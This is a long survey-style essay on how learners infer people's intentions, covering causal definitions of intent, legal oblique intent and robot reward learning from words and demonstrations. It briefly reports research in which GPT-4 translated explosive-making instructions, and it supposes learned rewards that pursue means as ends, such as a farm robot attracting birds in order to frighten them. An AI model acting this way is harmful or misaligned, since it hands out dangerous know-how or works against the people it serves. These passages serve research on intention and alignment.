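A simplified version of the researchers' model, without the random noise, can be worked out by hand. Suppose there is one stranger on the main track and two on the side track, and Hank throws the switch. Nobody who wanted them all to live would do this, so he must have intended to kill the two. Now suppose the person on the main track is his brother. In about 45% of draws Hank throws the switch only to save his brother, and in about 9% he throws it and wants the two dead. Given that he throws it, the probability that he intended to kill them is therefore about 0.17. If the brother were on the side track and two strangers were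 on the main track, throwing the switch would suggest that Hank either values all lives equally or wanted his brother dead.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the full model with the judgements of 100 people recruited online. They used 11 arrangements, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track, and Hank always threw the switch. Participants said whether throwing it was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated how much more he valued loved ones than other people. The phrase "in order to" avoids the double meaning that "intentionally" has in Knobe's experiments.

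In every arrangement, participants were more likely to think that Hank meant to save people than that he meant to kill. They inferred an intention to kill most often when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he turned the trolley towards his brother. The model predicted whether people would find the action permissible by giving a weight of 0.8 to the probability that he intended harm and 0.2 to the net number of lives saved. Its predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97, or 0.95 with three parameters instead of five.

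The fit is close, but all 11 arrangements used the simple side track, where killing one group never helps save the other. The correlation is therefore good evidence about how people infer desires but weak evidence about how they tell means from side effects. The researchers' evidence for that distinction is an earlier finding that people object more to throwing the switch when the side track is a loop.

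### Hitting without killing

The loop track rejoins the main line before it reaches the five, so the trolley will kill them unless it hits the man on the loop and stops. The table shows the value of throwing the switch with one effect removed, ignoring the tiny effort it takes.

| Effect removed | Side track | Loop track |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| The man's death | 5 | 5 |
| The man's being hit, and so his death | 5 | 0 |
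| The rescue of the five | −1 | −1 |

In the loop case, Hank would have no reason to throw the switch if the trolley weren't going to hit the man, so he intends the trolley to hit him. But the trolley would stop just as well if the man survived, so Hank does not intend to kill him.

Many people will think this lets Hank off too lightly. This is the closeness problem, which also came up with Markoč's bomber. Some harms are so closely tied to a means that it seems a quibble to say the agent intended only the means, but it is hard to say how close the tie must be.

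One could instead merge the two effects into a single variable for the man's death. In that model, the death stops the trolley, so Hank intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model is appropriate if Hank cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. They conclude that intention depends on the choice of variables. This fits the idea that intentions depend on how the agent sees the situation, but it also means that a modeller can change whether the death counts as intended by choosing different variables.

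People don't necessarily intend everything that follows from what they intend. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes the problem of side effects in formal logics of intention, which arises if a logic implies that someone who intends one thing must also intend everything it entails, or even everything equivalent to it. For example, if having a tooth pulled necessarily hurt, such a logic would imply that anyone who intends to have a tooth pulled also intends to be in pain.

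The philosopher Warren Quinn kept the narrow account of intention and changed the moral rule. He thought it especially hard to justify deliberately involving someone in a plan that one foresees will harm them, even if one does not intend the harm. Hank does this in the loop case but not in the side-track case.

Separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying are safer for a learner predicting what Hank will do. Hank would gladly stop the trolley in a way that hit the man but left him alive, and a model with a single variable cannot represent that option. A learner inferring a rule has to be more careful, because Hank's action on the loop breaks "never hit anyone as a means" but not "never kill anyone as a means".

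### Guaranteeing an effect instead of removing it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner replace the influence diagram with a causal model, in which an equation determines each variable's value from the variables that influence it. They add the agent's probabilities for how the world might be and his utility for each complete outcome. They then hold an effect at the value it would have under his actual action, rather than removing it, and let him act differently. He intends to affect a set of variables if that set is contained in a minimal set that, when held fixed in this way, gives some alternative at least as much expected utility as his actual action.

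In the farmhand example, removing the birds' flight means that they stay whatever he does, and guaranteeing it means that they leave whatever he does. Either change makes the seed-saver take the road. The two changes give different results for the man whose wheels turn up seed and who relies on the birds leaving. He takes the road if the birds would stay, so by the 2015 definition he intends to frighten them. But he is in a hurry, so he still crosses if they would leave anyway. Only a guarantee of saving the time makes the road as good, so by the 2018 definition he does not intend to frighten the birds. The 2018 result agrees with Kamm's view of such cases.

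However, the change does not give Kamm's answer about the army. If the facility were certain to be destroyed without a raid, nobody would die and the residents would rebuild it. The army could skip the raid only if both the destruction and the deaths were guaranteed. The deaths therefore belong to a minimal set, and the army intends them. They preserve what the army was trying to achieve, whereas the birds' flight in the tractor case only prevents a loss that the crossing itself would cause.

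The 2018 definition also specifies which alternatives to compare, because the intended effects can depend on them. Suppose Daniel can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, fund one that supports two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run. He chooses the first programme, which scores 8. If the five schools were guaranteed, the other programme would score 9 and he would switch. Guaranteeing the four clinics would not make him switch, so compared with the other programme, he seems to intend only to support schools. Compared with doing nothing, though, he intends both, because he would give up the programme only if the schools and the clinics were both guaranteed. Similarly, the hurried farmhand intends to reach the gate if the alternative was to stay in the yard, but intends only to save time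 if the alternative was the road.

A minimal set can still leave out an end when it includes the means to that end. A student studies because she wants good grades, worth 10 to her, and the job they will bring, also worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job and removes her reason to study, so the minimal set contains only the grades, and by this definition she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which gives the value of the grades its own node. She then intends to get the job as well, but the modeller has to know to add the variable.

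*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) identifies another fault in the 2018 definition, which distinguishes intending to affect something from intending a particular result. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. The definition treats the best result the agent thinks possible as the intended one, even if the agent cannot influence whether it happens. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and is rewarded when the user watches. Its best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which the algorithm cannot bring about. By the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in that case.

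In Ward and colleagues' own definition, an outcome is guaranteed only in particular circumstances, and the set of circumstances must also be minimal. A sleeping user will keep the video running whatever the algorithm recommends. Guaranteeing that outcome while the user sleeps makes no difference, so the minimal set excludes those circumstances. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome under this definition, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

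### Side effects the law counts as intended

Ashton applies the 2015 and 2018 definitions to a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. The payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value. He would plant the bomb even if nobody died, so by both definitions he intends to collect the money but not to kill the passengers.

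Ashton objects that this is not enough for criminal law, because defendants could escape by claiming that a harm was only a side effect. In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he knew it, which lawyers call oblique intent. Under Ashton's formal definition, someone obliquely intends a side effect if he intends some other result and the probability of the side effect is above a threshold, given either his action or the success of his plan. The second condition covers a bomber whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly be dead if his plan succeeds and he gets his payout.

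*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes oblique intent from intending a necessary step towards an end. The law treats such a step as directly intended. For example, an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

Oblique intent would make Hank answerable for the death on the loop if the trolley was almost certain to kill the man. But the same is true on the side track, so oblique intent cannot explain why people judge the two cases differently. Both hurried farmhands also obliquely intended to frighten the birds, because they knew the engine would do so. A court may not need to know more than this, and it can apply the test without knowing the defendant's utilities, but a learner needs those utilities to predict whether a farmhand would choose a quiet tractor.

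### Testing a trained system

Direct intention normally depends on an agent's beliefs and values, which can be hard to read from a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a definition based on behaviour. A tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have had the same effect, the system intended the outcome under this definition.

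They prove that this agrees with their subjective definition under two conditions. The system must choose an optimal policy under every possible change to its environment, and it must choose its policy over the alternative only when that policy is strictly better. The second condition matters when the policies tie. If a robot tractor kept driving at birds that were about to leave anyway, because doing so was no worse than the alternative, the test would not detect that it had originally meant to scare them.

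Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. With the coin directly in front of it, this agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did stop running to the end. There were too many combinations of outcomes for Ward and colleagues to test them all.

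They also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana but continued when he mentioned an apple. In another conversation, it translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have led the model to recognise what the text was, or to give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the extra sentence was supposed to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it also changed something else. Questioning a person can have similar side effects, for instance by drawing his attention to a harm he had not thought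 about.

One changed scenario may not be enough to judge a trained policy that acts under uncertainty. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) starts with a recorded trace and calculates two quantities for an event such as a collision. The scope of agency measures how much the system could influence whether the event happened, and the intention-quotient measures how close its decisions were to the best ones for making it happen. If the scope of agency is large enough, a high quotient is evidence that the system acted intentionally, and a low one is evidence against it. If the quotient falls in between, or the system had too little influence, the method generates variations on the scenario and averages the results, repeating this until it can reach a conclusion or hits a limit set by the user. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025),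 presents the method as a way to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

A high quotient does not by itself distinguish an aim from a side effect. In the tractor case, crossing the field is the best way both to frighten the birds and to save time. The result therefore depends on whether the variations include mornings when the two goals have different best routes.

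### Changing one effect for a person

Nobody can rerun a person's past decision the way a tester reruns a program. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, proposes blocking one effect in the real world and observing whether people keep doing the action. Suppose playing sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which helps them live longer. Playing sport also wins them medals. To find out whether they play for the medals, an experimenter could bar a randomly chosen group from competitions and see whether that group plays less.

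Effects in a chain are harder to separate. Preventing weight loss would also prevent fitness, so it could not show which of them people wanted. Compagno suggests using a protein-free diet to prevent fitness but not weight loss. If people keep playing, neither fitness nor a longer life was their reason. But blocking effects one at a time will miss people who have two aims, each sufficient on its own, as it did with the two insurance policies. Comparing groups also shows only what people usually play for, not why a particular person played.

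With a single demonstrator, the learner can ask how a change would have affected the decision, and use the model to choose which change to ask about. If the farmhand may only have been relying on the birds to leave, asking whether he would have crossed if they had stayed won't distinguish him from the seed-saver. The learner should instead ask, "Would you have crossed the field if the birds had been about to leave anyway?" The seed-saver and the man who wanted the birds gone would answer no. Both hurried men and the man whose wheels turn up seed would answer yes.

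The learner can separate the two who answered no by asking, "Would you have driven at the birds if the seed had already been spoiled?" In the model, this cuts the arrow from the birds' flight to the seed. The man who wanted the birds gone would still have driven at them, but the one who wanted to save the seed would not.

If the farmhand had two aims, each sufficient on its own, changing any single effect would not alter his choice. Five possible effects give 31 combinations, which a program can easily test but which are too many to ask a person about. The learner can ask about the five single effects first, and about the ten pairs only if the farmhand says he would still have crossed in every case.

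## How do learning systems use what demonstrators say?

Several groups of robotics researchers have built systems that learn from words as well as behaviour, mostly for robot arms that handle household objects. In some of these systems, the person says what matters while he demonstrates. In others, the learner names something it is unsure about and asks for help, or asks him to comment on a contrasting case. All of these systems describe behaviour by its features, which are measurable quantities such as the distance between a mug and a laptop, and use what the person says to work out which features the reward function should depend on.

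### Saying what matters

Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee along a path that curves away from a laptop and towards himself. He may want the mug kept away from the laptop, brought close to him, or both. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) lets him add a sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop". Earlier systems gave the reward model such a sentence as an extra input, and the model had to learn from examples what it implied. With few examples, such a model can still learn an accidental pattern, for instance that the mug always ended up near the person.

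At each moment, a list of 19 numbers describes the scene. Three give the position of the robot's hand, nine its orientation, and seven the positions of the person, the laptop and the table top. Masked IRL gives a language model (GPT-4o) the instruction and a description of this list. The model marks each number 1 if it is relevant to the instruction and 0 if it is not, and these ones and zeros form the mask. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and drops the rest.

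The simplest way to use a mask is to delete the numbers marked 0, but then a single mistake by the language model would hide something relevant for good. Masked IRL instead trains the reward model to ignore those numbers. It takes a state from a demonstration, adds random noise to one of the numbers marked 0, and measures how much the reward changes. These changes add up to the masking loss:

L_mask = sum over states s and numbers j of (1 − m_j) × |r(s with j disturbed) − r(s)|

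Here m_j is the mask's entry for number j, and r is the reward given the sentence. Where m_j is 1, the term vanishes and the model can use that number freely. Training minimises the usual maximum-entropy loss, which is small when the demonstrated paths are probable, plus the masking loss multiplied by a constant. A number that the mask drops by mistake can therefore still affect the reward if the demonstrations support its use strongly enough.

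People also say things like "Stay away" without saying from what. Masked IRL then gives another language model (GPT-5) the words, the demonstrated path, and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks it for a clearer instruction that would explain how the paths differ. If the demonstrated path rises away from the table and the shortest path does not, the person probably meant "Stay away from the table". The words also help to interpret the path, because "away" rules out that the person was trying to get close to something. If several clarifications fit, the system trains on all of them.

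Hwang and colleagues first tested this on simulated people with preferences about five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and how upright it was. Each simulated person could want more of a feature, want less of it or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. They trained the models on 40 of these, adjusted them on 30 new ones, and counted how often the learned reward gave the better of two unfamiliar paths a higher score. A model that used the sentence only as an input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Deleting the masked numbers worked well with perfect masks but badly with the language model's masks, especially when there were many demonstrations.

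To make the vague instructions, the researchers took six simple preferences and left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The table shows how accurate the masks were.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
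| Vague, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The language model marked too much when the instruction was vague. Clarifying the instruction removed many of the false marks, along with a few correct ones. Reward models trained on clarified instructions also did better on new preferences. However, the researchers trained them on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so a single attempt would probably do somewhat worse.

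Masked IRL also worked on a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who moved it by hand. The gap between the paths it chose and the best available path was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks, than for the model that used sentences only as an input. But the experts demonstrated preferences that the researchers had chosen, and nobody in these experiments explained their own actions.

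A mask treats whatever the person leaves out as irrelevant. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which asks people what made one example better than another, similarly assumes that what people choose to describe reveals which features matter to them. This is often reasonable, but it can fail for side effects. If the farmhand explains his drive by saying "I had to get to the gate", he may be indifferent to the birds or he may regret disturbing them, but a learner that takes silence as a lack of interest will conclude that he is indifferent.

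### Naming what the learner is unsure of

A demonstration can also leave a feature out. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone teaching a robot to carry coffee. He always keeps the cup upright, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes well clear of it. He may not care about the laptop, or he may care but have had too much else to think about. The researchers' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), looks for features like this and asks the demonstrator about them.

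ASQ's model of the person has two numbers for each feature. The weight θ is how much the feature matters to him, and the attention β is how consistently he takes it into account while demonstrating. If φ is the feature's total along a path, the probability that he takes the path is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

with one term for each feature. Because β and θ appear only as a product, behaviour cannot separate them. Suppose two paths differ only in that one keeps the mug a unit further from the laptop. If θ is 2 and β is 1, he takes the further path with probability 0.88. If θ is 0, he does not care, and the probability is 0.5. If θ is 2 but β is 0, he cares just as much as the first man but is not paying attention, and the probability is again 0.5. The likelihood ratio between indifference and inattention is therefore 1, as it was between the four accounts of the farmhand. An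 ordinary learner assumes that he attends equally to everything, and concludes that the laptop does not matter to him.

ASQ first infers which features the person may have neglected. A feature that he ignores should vary more from path to path than one that he controls, so ASQ calculates each feature's variance across the demonstrations. Some features vary more than others regardless of attention, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who attended to each possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when he did not. With four features, there are 16 possible sets of neglected ones. ASQ uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior probability for each set with the observed variances, and selects the most probable set.

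The prior comes from a language model, which judges whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored a feature. In simulations, this stopped the robot from asking about an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker also on the table. However, it would also stop the robot from asking about the apple when someone has an unusual concern, such as keeping coffee away from it.

The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. The person responds by moving the arm rather than speaking. ASQ fits a single set of weights to the old and new demonstrations but assumes different attention in each. In the old ones, it sets attention low for the neglected features and high for the others, and in the new ones it does the reverse. The weight on the laptop feature therefore depends mostly on the new demonstrations, and the other weights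 depend mostly on the old ones. If the person still passes the laptop at random distances when he is thinking about it, the laptop feature's weight will be close to zero, and the robot can reasonably conclude that he doesn't care how close the arm gets to it.

Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. In the three conditions, the robot only asked for a demonstration, first carried out the path it currently rated best, or named the feature it was unsure about. Each participant did two tasks in each condition and gave three demonstrations per task. The researchers combined these with a prepared set of initial demonstrations to learn a reward function. They then measured the quality of the paths it selected, scaled by the range between the worst and best test paths.

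| What the robot did before the demonstration | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed the path it rated best | −0.016 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, though a gain of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range.

The improvement depended on the reweighting. When the researchers gave everything equal weight in fitting the demonstrations that followed a named feature, the reward fell by 0.017, much as in the other conditions. When they reweighted all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues reply that a learner cannot justify reweighting unless it has told the person what to attend to. Participants who watched the robot, for instance, often focused on a feature other than the neglected one. If this is right, much of the value of naming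 a feature comes from helping the learner interpret the demonstrations that follow.

Participants responded to the request. When the robot asked about its distance from the person, their average distances from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as without guidance, which suggests that they were less concerned about the laptop. But they understood the request in two ways. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some participants brought the mug fairly close to show a safe working distance, and others kept it as far away as they could.

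The experiment did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is whether ASQ can recognise real indifference and what people do when a robot asks about the wrong thing. Merker and colleagues told participants in advance to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people, and reminded them before each condition. The robot always named a feature that the initial demonstrations really had neglected. The researchers suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all. With the farmhand, it could ask "Do you mind whether the birds are disturbed?" before asking him to drive again.

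*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two simulated paths. The learner keeps what it learned about the features the demonstrations showed well and discards what it inferred about the neglected ones. It then asks the person which path they prefer and tells them which feature to concentrate on. In a study of another 12 people, discarding the misleading evidence and naming the feature each improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it more. Again, the researchers gave participants the objectives and gave the learner the correct list of neglected features.

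Their simulations also showed a drawback of directing attention. When only one feature was unclear, naming it helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued, because answers about one feature do not show how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. If the farmhand thinks only about the birds, his answers may show that he wants to spare them, but not how many minutes he would give up to do so.

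### Showing a contrasting case

In a pilot study for *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked five people to list all the features that mattered in tasks for a simulated robot that moves objects around a table. None of the five picked out the right features more often than chance.

Two people listed too many features. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, they included the colours of both objects, because they did not know what would affect the robot and wanted to be safe. The other three listed too few. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the target's colour but not its shape, because the target in front of them was a pan and it did not occur to them that it could be anything else. Both groups probably knew the task but had trouble imagining the other scenes in which the robot might have to do it.

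Peng and colleagues therefore show people such a scene. Suppose a robot that learned to fetch ceramic mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner demonstrates once how to fetch it. The system then searches for the fewest features of the scene it could change so that the robot, without further training, would keep each action within a small distance of the owner's. If changing the mug to ceramic is enough, the system shows the owner the robot's runs with the glass and ceramic mugs and asks whether the material should matter. If he says no, it copies his demonstration with mugs of other materials and retrains the robot on the copies. It does not do this if he says yes, perhaps because he thinks of the glass object as a cup and not a mug.

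In the main study, 20 people each answered questions about 12 tasks in three simulated environments. When they saw the contrasting case as well as the failure, they identified the cause of the failure significantly more accurately. The difference was largest in the environment with the most possibilities, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. In the published procedure, participants saw the failure alone before they saw the contrasting case, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

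The researchers also assigned goals that made the changed feature either relevant or irrelevant. For example, the goal might be to reach a blue object when the contrasting case had a red one. When the feature was relevant, participants correctly said so 79% of the time. They were evidently considering the goal rather than just approving whatever the system showed them, although the goals were not their own.

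The learner could show the farmhand a similar pair of clips, one of the field with birds and one without, and ask whether the tractor should cross in both. This would distinguish the two hurried men from the other two, as a real morning without birds would. He would not have to think of the second scene himself, which three of the five people in the pilot could not do. Peng and colleagues used their clips only for circumstances that confused a robot, such as colour and shape, and did not ask about the effects of anyone's actions.

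In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the contrast but had a language model explain it. Their system starts with a reward function that lacks some relevant feature and computes the best path under it. A language model compares this path with the person's demonstration, names one feature that would explain the difference, and writes code to calculate it. The system adds the feature, refits the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, and repeats until its best path is close to the demonstration.

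This often worked better than letting a language model write the reward function without a contrast. In a simulated coffee-carrying task, scored from 0 (worst path) to 1 (best), the system scored 0.90 with the contrast and 0.63 without it when the missing feature was distance from a laptop. When the missing feature was distance from a person, the contrast made no real difference (0.66 with it, 0.67 without). No human judged the explanations, and in the simulations the system used the true features to decide when to stop. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the language model's predictions match what the person wants. Masked IRL later also compared two paths, and added the person's own words.

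*GIFT* (2026) goes further and has a language model guess the person's motive. The prompt warns against answers as general as "The human prefers to avoid objects" and gives a more specific one as a better example, in which the person wants to keep food at a safe distance from sharp tools. Such a motive could in principle identify an end. But if a language model compares the farmhand's drive across the field with the drive by road, it will find that he saved time, saved the seed and frightened the birds, which are the columns of his reward table. The comparison does not show which of these motivated him. The language model would probably choose the most common motive, so it would be least reliable about people with unusual motives.

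### Asking for reasons

The systems described so far learn which features matter, but a feature can matter as an end, a means or a regretted side effect. The table shows what the farmhand might reveal in each exchange if he answers honestly.

| Farmhand | Features he might mention | How he drives when asked to focus on the birds | Should the tractor cross if there are no birds? |
|---|---|---|---|
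| In a hurry, regrets it | Time, perhaps birds | Further from them, if he can spare the time | Yes |
| In a hurry, does not care | Time | As before | Yes |
| Saving the seed | Seed or birds | At them | No |
| Wants the birds gone | Birds | At them | No |

Together, the answers separate the hurried men from the other two, and usually separate regret from indifference. Unless the seed-saver mentions the seed, they don't distinguish him from the man who wants the birds gone. If he mentions it, Masked IRL would train a reward that depends on the seed and ignores the birds, which is correct for someone who drove them off only to save the seed. But he could equally well say "I was driving off the birds". The mask would then keep the birds, and the learner would treat their flight as valuable in itself.

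This mistake can be serious. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), common methods of learning rewards tend to give a high reward to states from which the person expects good things later, even when the person doesn't value the states themselves. The paper gives a simple example in which a learner that treats means as ends produces highly undesirable outcomes, although one might expect it to work through the same steps as the person. On the farm, a learner that valued the birds' flight for its own sake might attract more birds so that it could frighten them.

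The natural remedy is to ask the farmhand why he wanted the birds to leave. Little research from 2025 or 2026 involves asking demonstrators such questions. Researchers have mostly studied the reasons people give for preferring one clip of a robot to another.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of someone who needs a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, he prefers the robot to pick up a large red box and not a small blue one, so a learner cannot tell whether he cares about size or colour. If he adds "because it picks up the large box", it can. Their system, ReCouPLe, represents each clip as a vector φ and each reason as a vector ψ, and splits the clip's vector in two:

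φ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ + remainder

The first part points in the direction of the reason, and the remainder is at right angles to it. In the stricter of two versions, training makes the first part account for the preference and pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both clips' rewards. The remainder can still contain information that is useful for the task but did not decide this comparison.

The researchers tested ReCouPLe on simulated cubes and swapped the colours after training. On one picking task, the stricter version gave the higher reward to the correct clip in 82% of pairs, compared with 60% for a similar system that had no reasons. In another test, it was right in 78% of pairs even when three quarters of the training comparisons came without a reason. If the farmhand said "because it saves the seed", the same method could credit the saved seed rather than the birds' flight. However,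 a program generated all the reasons in these experiments. It either repeated that the cube was larger or chose a reason according to how much each part of the true reward had contributed to the preference. Hwang and colleagues note that real people's reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) showed human annotators 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot. For each pair, an annotator chose the better clip and ticked reasons from a list that included "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the ticked reasons. A robot trained with this model and the ordinary task reward reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained with the task reward alone.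 This comparison does not show how much the reasons contributed, because the second robot was trained without any human feedback. The reasons also describe only the quality of the robot's path, so ticking "safe clearance" indicates that distance matters to the annotator, but not whether he wants to protect the robot or the obstacle.

Other systems ask what a person's goals are but not why the person has them. The learner in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) tracks which intermediate states it knows are the person's unstated subgoals and which it knows are not. It counts a task as successful only if the robot passes through every subgoal on the way to the final goal, so every subgoal becomes a requirement, whether the person wanted it for its own sake or only as a step toward something else. If driving off the birds were a subgoal for the man saving the seed, the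 learner would still require the robot to drive them off after someone had covered the seed with netting.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) uses language models to write questions about what a person wants from a robot, given the robot's incomplete list of goals and the plan the person expects it to follow. The questions are open-ended, so they could include "why" questions, but another language model answers them in the person's place. That model receives the person's true goals in its instructions, whereas a real person may have to work out or reconstruct their own.

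The work closest to asking people about their own decisions comes from psychology. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for a model of how each participant made risky choices. They ran the search once with the choices alone and once with a record of what the participant had said while thinking aloud. With the spoken thoughts, the models predicted unseen data significantly better. For 69.4% of participants, the search also found a different type of model, with a general shift from models that compare the options explicitly to models that combine the considerations into an overall value.

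The better predictions are evidence that what participants said was somewhat related to how they chose, since unrelated talk would not have helped. But the models describe how people weigh risks, not why they want the outcome. Participants also spoke while deciding, whereas the farmhand would have to explain a drive he had already finished.

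## How can a situation be chosen so that the demonstrator's choice gives the answer?

A learner can pick a test situation in which the demonstrator's possible goals would lead to different choices, so that the choice is evidence of the goal. For example, a man who struggles to explain a drive he has finished can still choose between two tractors. The situation can be real, simulated or only described.

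### The lamp and the forehead

In 2002 the psychologists György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-old infants an adult lighting a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free for some infants, while for others she was using both hands to hold a blanket around herself, as if she were cold. When the infants later had the lamp in front of them, 69% of those who had seen her hands free touched it with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

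The researchers proposed that infants consider what else the adult could have done. If her hands are full, using her head shows only that she wanted the light on. If her hands are free, she has passed over an easier method, so she presumably had some reason to use her head instead. The movement and the light were the same in both scenes, and only her alternatives differed.

A woman wrapped in a blanket is also an odd sight, which may have drawn the infants' attention away from her head. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) first reproduced the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the free-handed adult and 4 of 14 copying the one holding the blanket. With another group, the adult wore the blanket throughout five minutes of play before she turned to the lamp. These infants had more time to notice that she could not use her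 hands, so on the original explanation few should have copied her, but 11 of 15 did.

In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) found no significant difference between visible and covered hands in two studies of 63 children, although nearly half of the children copied the head movement. Their experimenters did not pretend to be cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less obvious. Heimann and colleagues also describe a third explanation, by Paulus and colleagues, that infants lean on their hands to reach the lamp and so more readily copy an adult whose hands are on the table. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue that the evidence for a version of this account can be explained in other ways.

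Two of the original researchers have since revised part of their account. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely concede that it could explain any result. If infants copied the adult, the explanation was that they assumed she had a hidden reason, and if they did not, it was that they had seen her hands were full. In a new experiment with 69 infants, the adult either looked at the infant and called the infant's name, or acted as though the infant were not there. Whether her hands were occupied made a significant difference only when she addressed the infant. Király and colleagues now think infants treat a demonstration addressed to them as a lesson in how one ought to use the lamp.

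The evidence that infants reason about an adult's alternatives is therefore mixed. The inference from free hands is still a good one for a learner to make, whether or not infants make it. But the learner should also know whether the demonstrator was trying to teach, because people may choose an awkward method just to show it to somebody.

### What a second environment rules out

The psychologists changed what the adult could do and kept her action the same. A learner can also change a demonstrator's options and see whether his action changes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a learner can discover this way. In their terms, an environment consists of the possible states, the available actions and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. An experiment is an environment together with the demonstrator's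 policy, which is what he would do in every state of that environment.

They assume that he acts perfectly. Ng and Russell had proved that a reward function R then makes his policy π optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P_a contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π contains them for the actions he chooses. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total reward he can expect from each state onwards. The condition means that he could never do better by taking some other action once and then going back to his policy.

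The reward functions that satisfy these inequalities, within fixed bounds, form the set consistent with the experiment. A second experiment gives another set. The true reward function must lie in both, so only the reward functions in their overlap remain candidates.

Suppose the farmhand values the time saved at t, the birds' leaving at b, the saved seed at s and the rough ride at −2. If he crosses while the birds are there, then t + b + s ≥ 2, which holds on all four accounts. If he also crosses on a morning without birds, then t ≥ 2, which excludes the seed-saver and the man who wants the birds gone, because t is 0 for both. If he takes the road that morning, then t ≤ 2, which excludes both hurried men.

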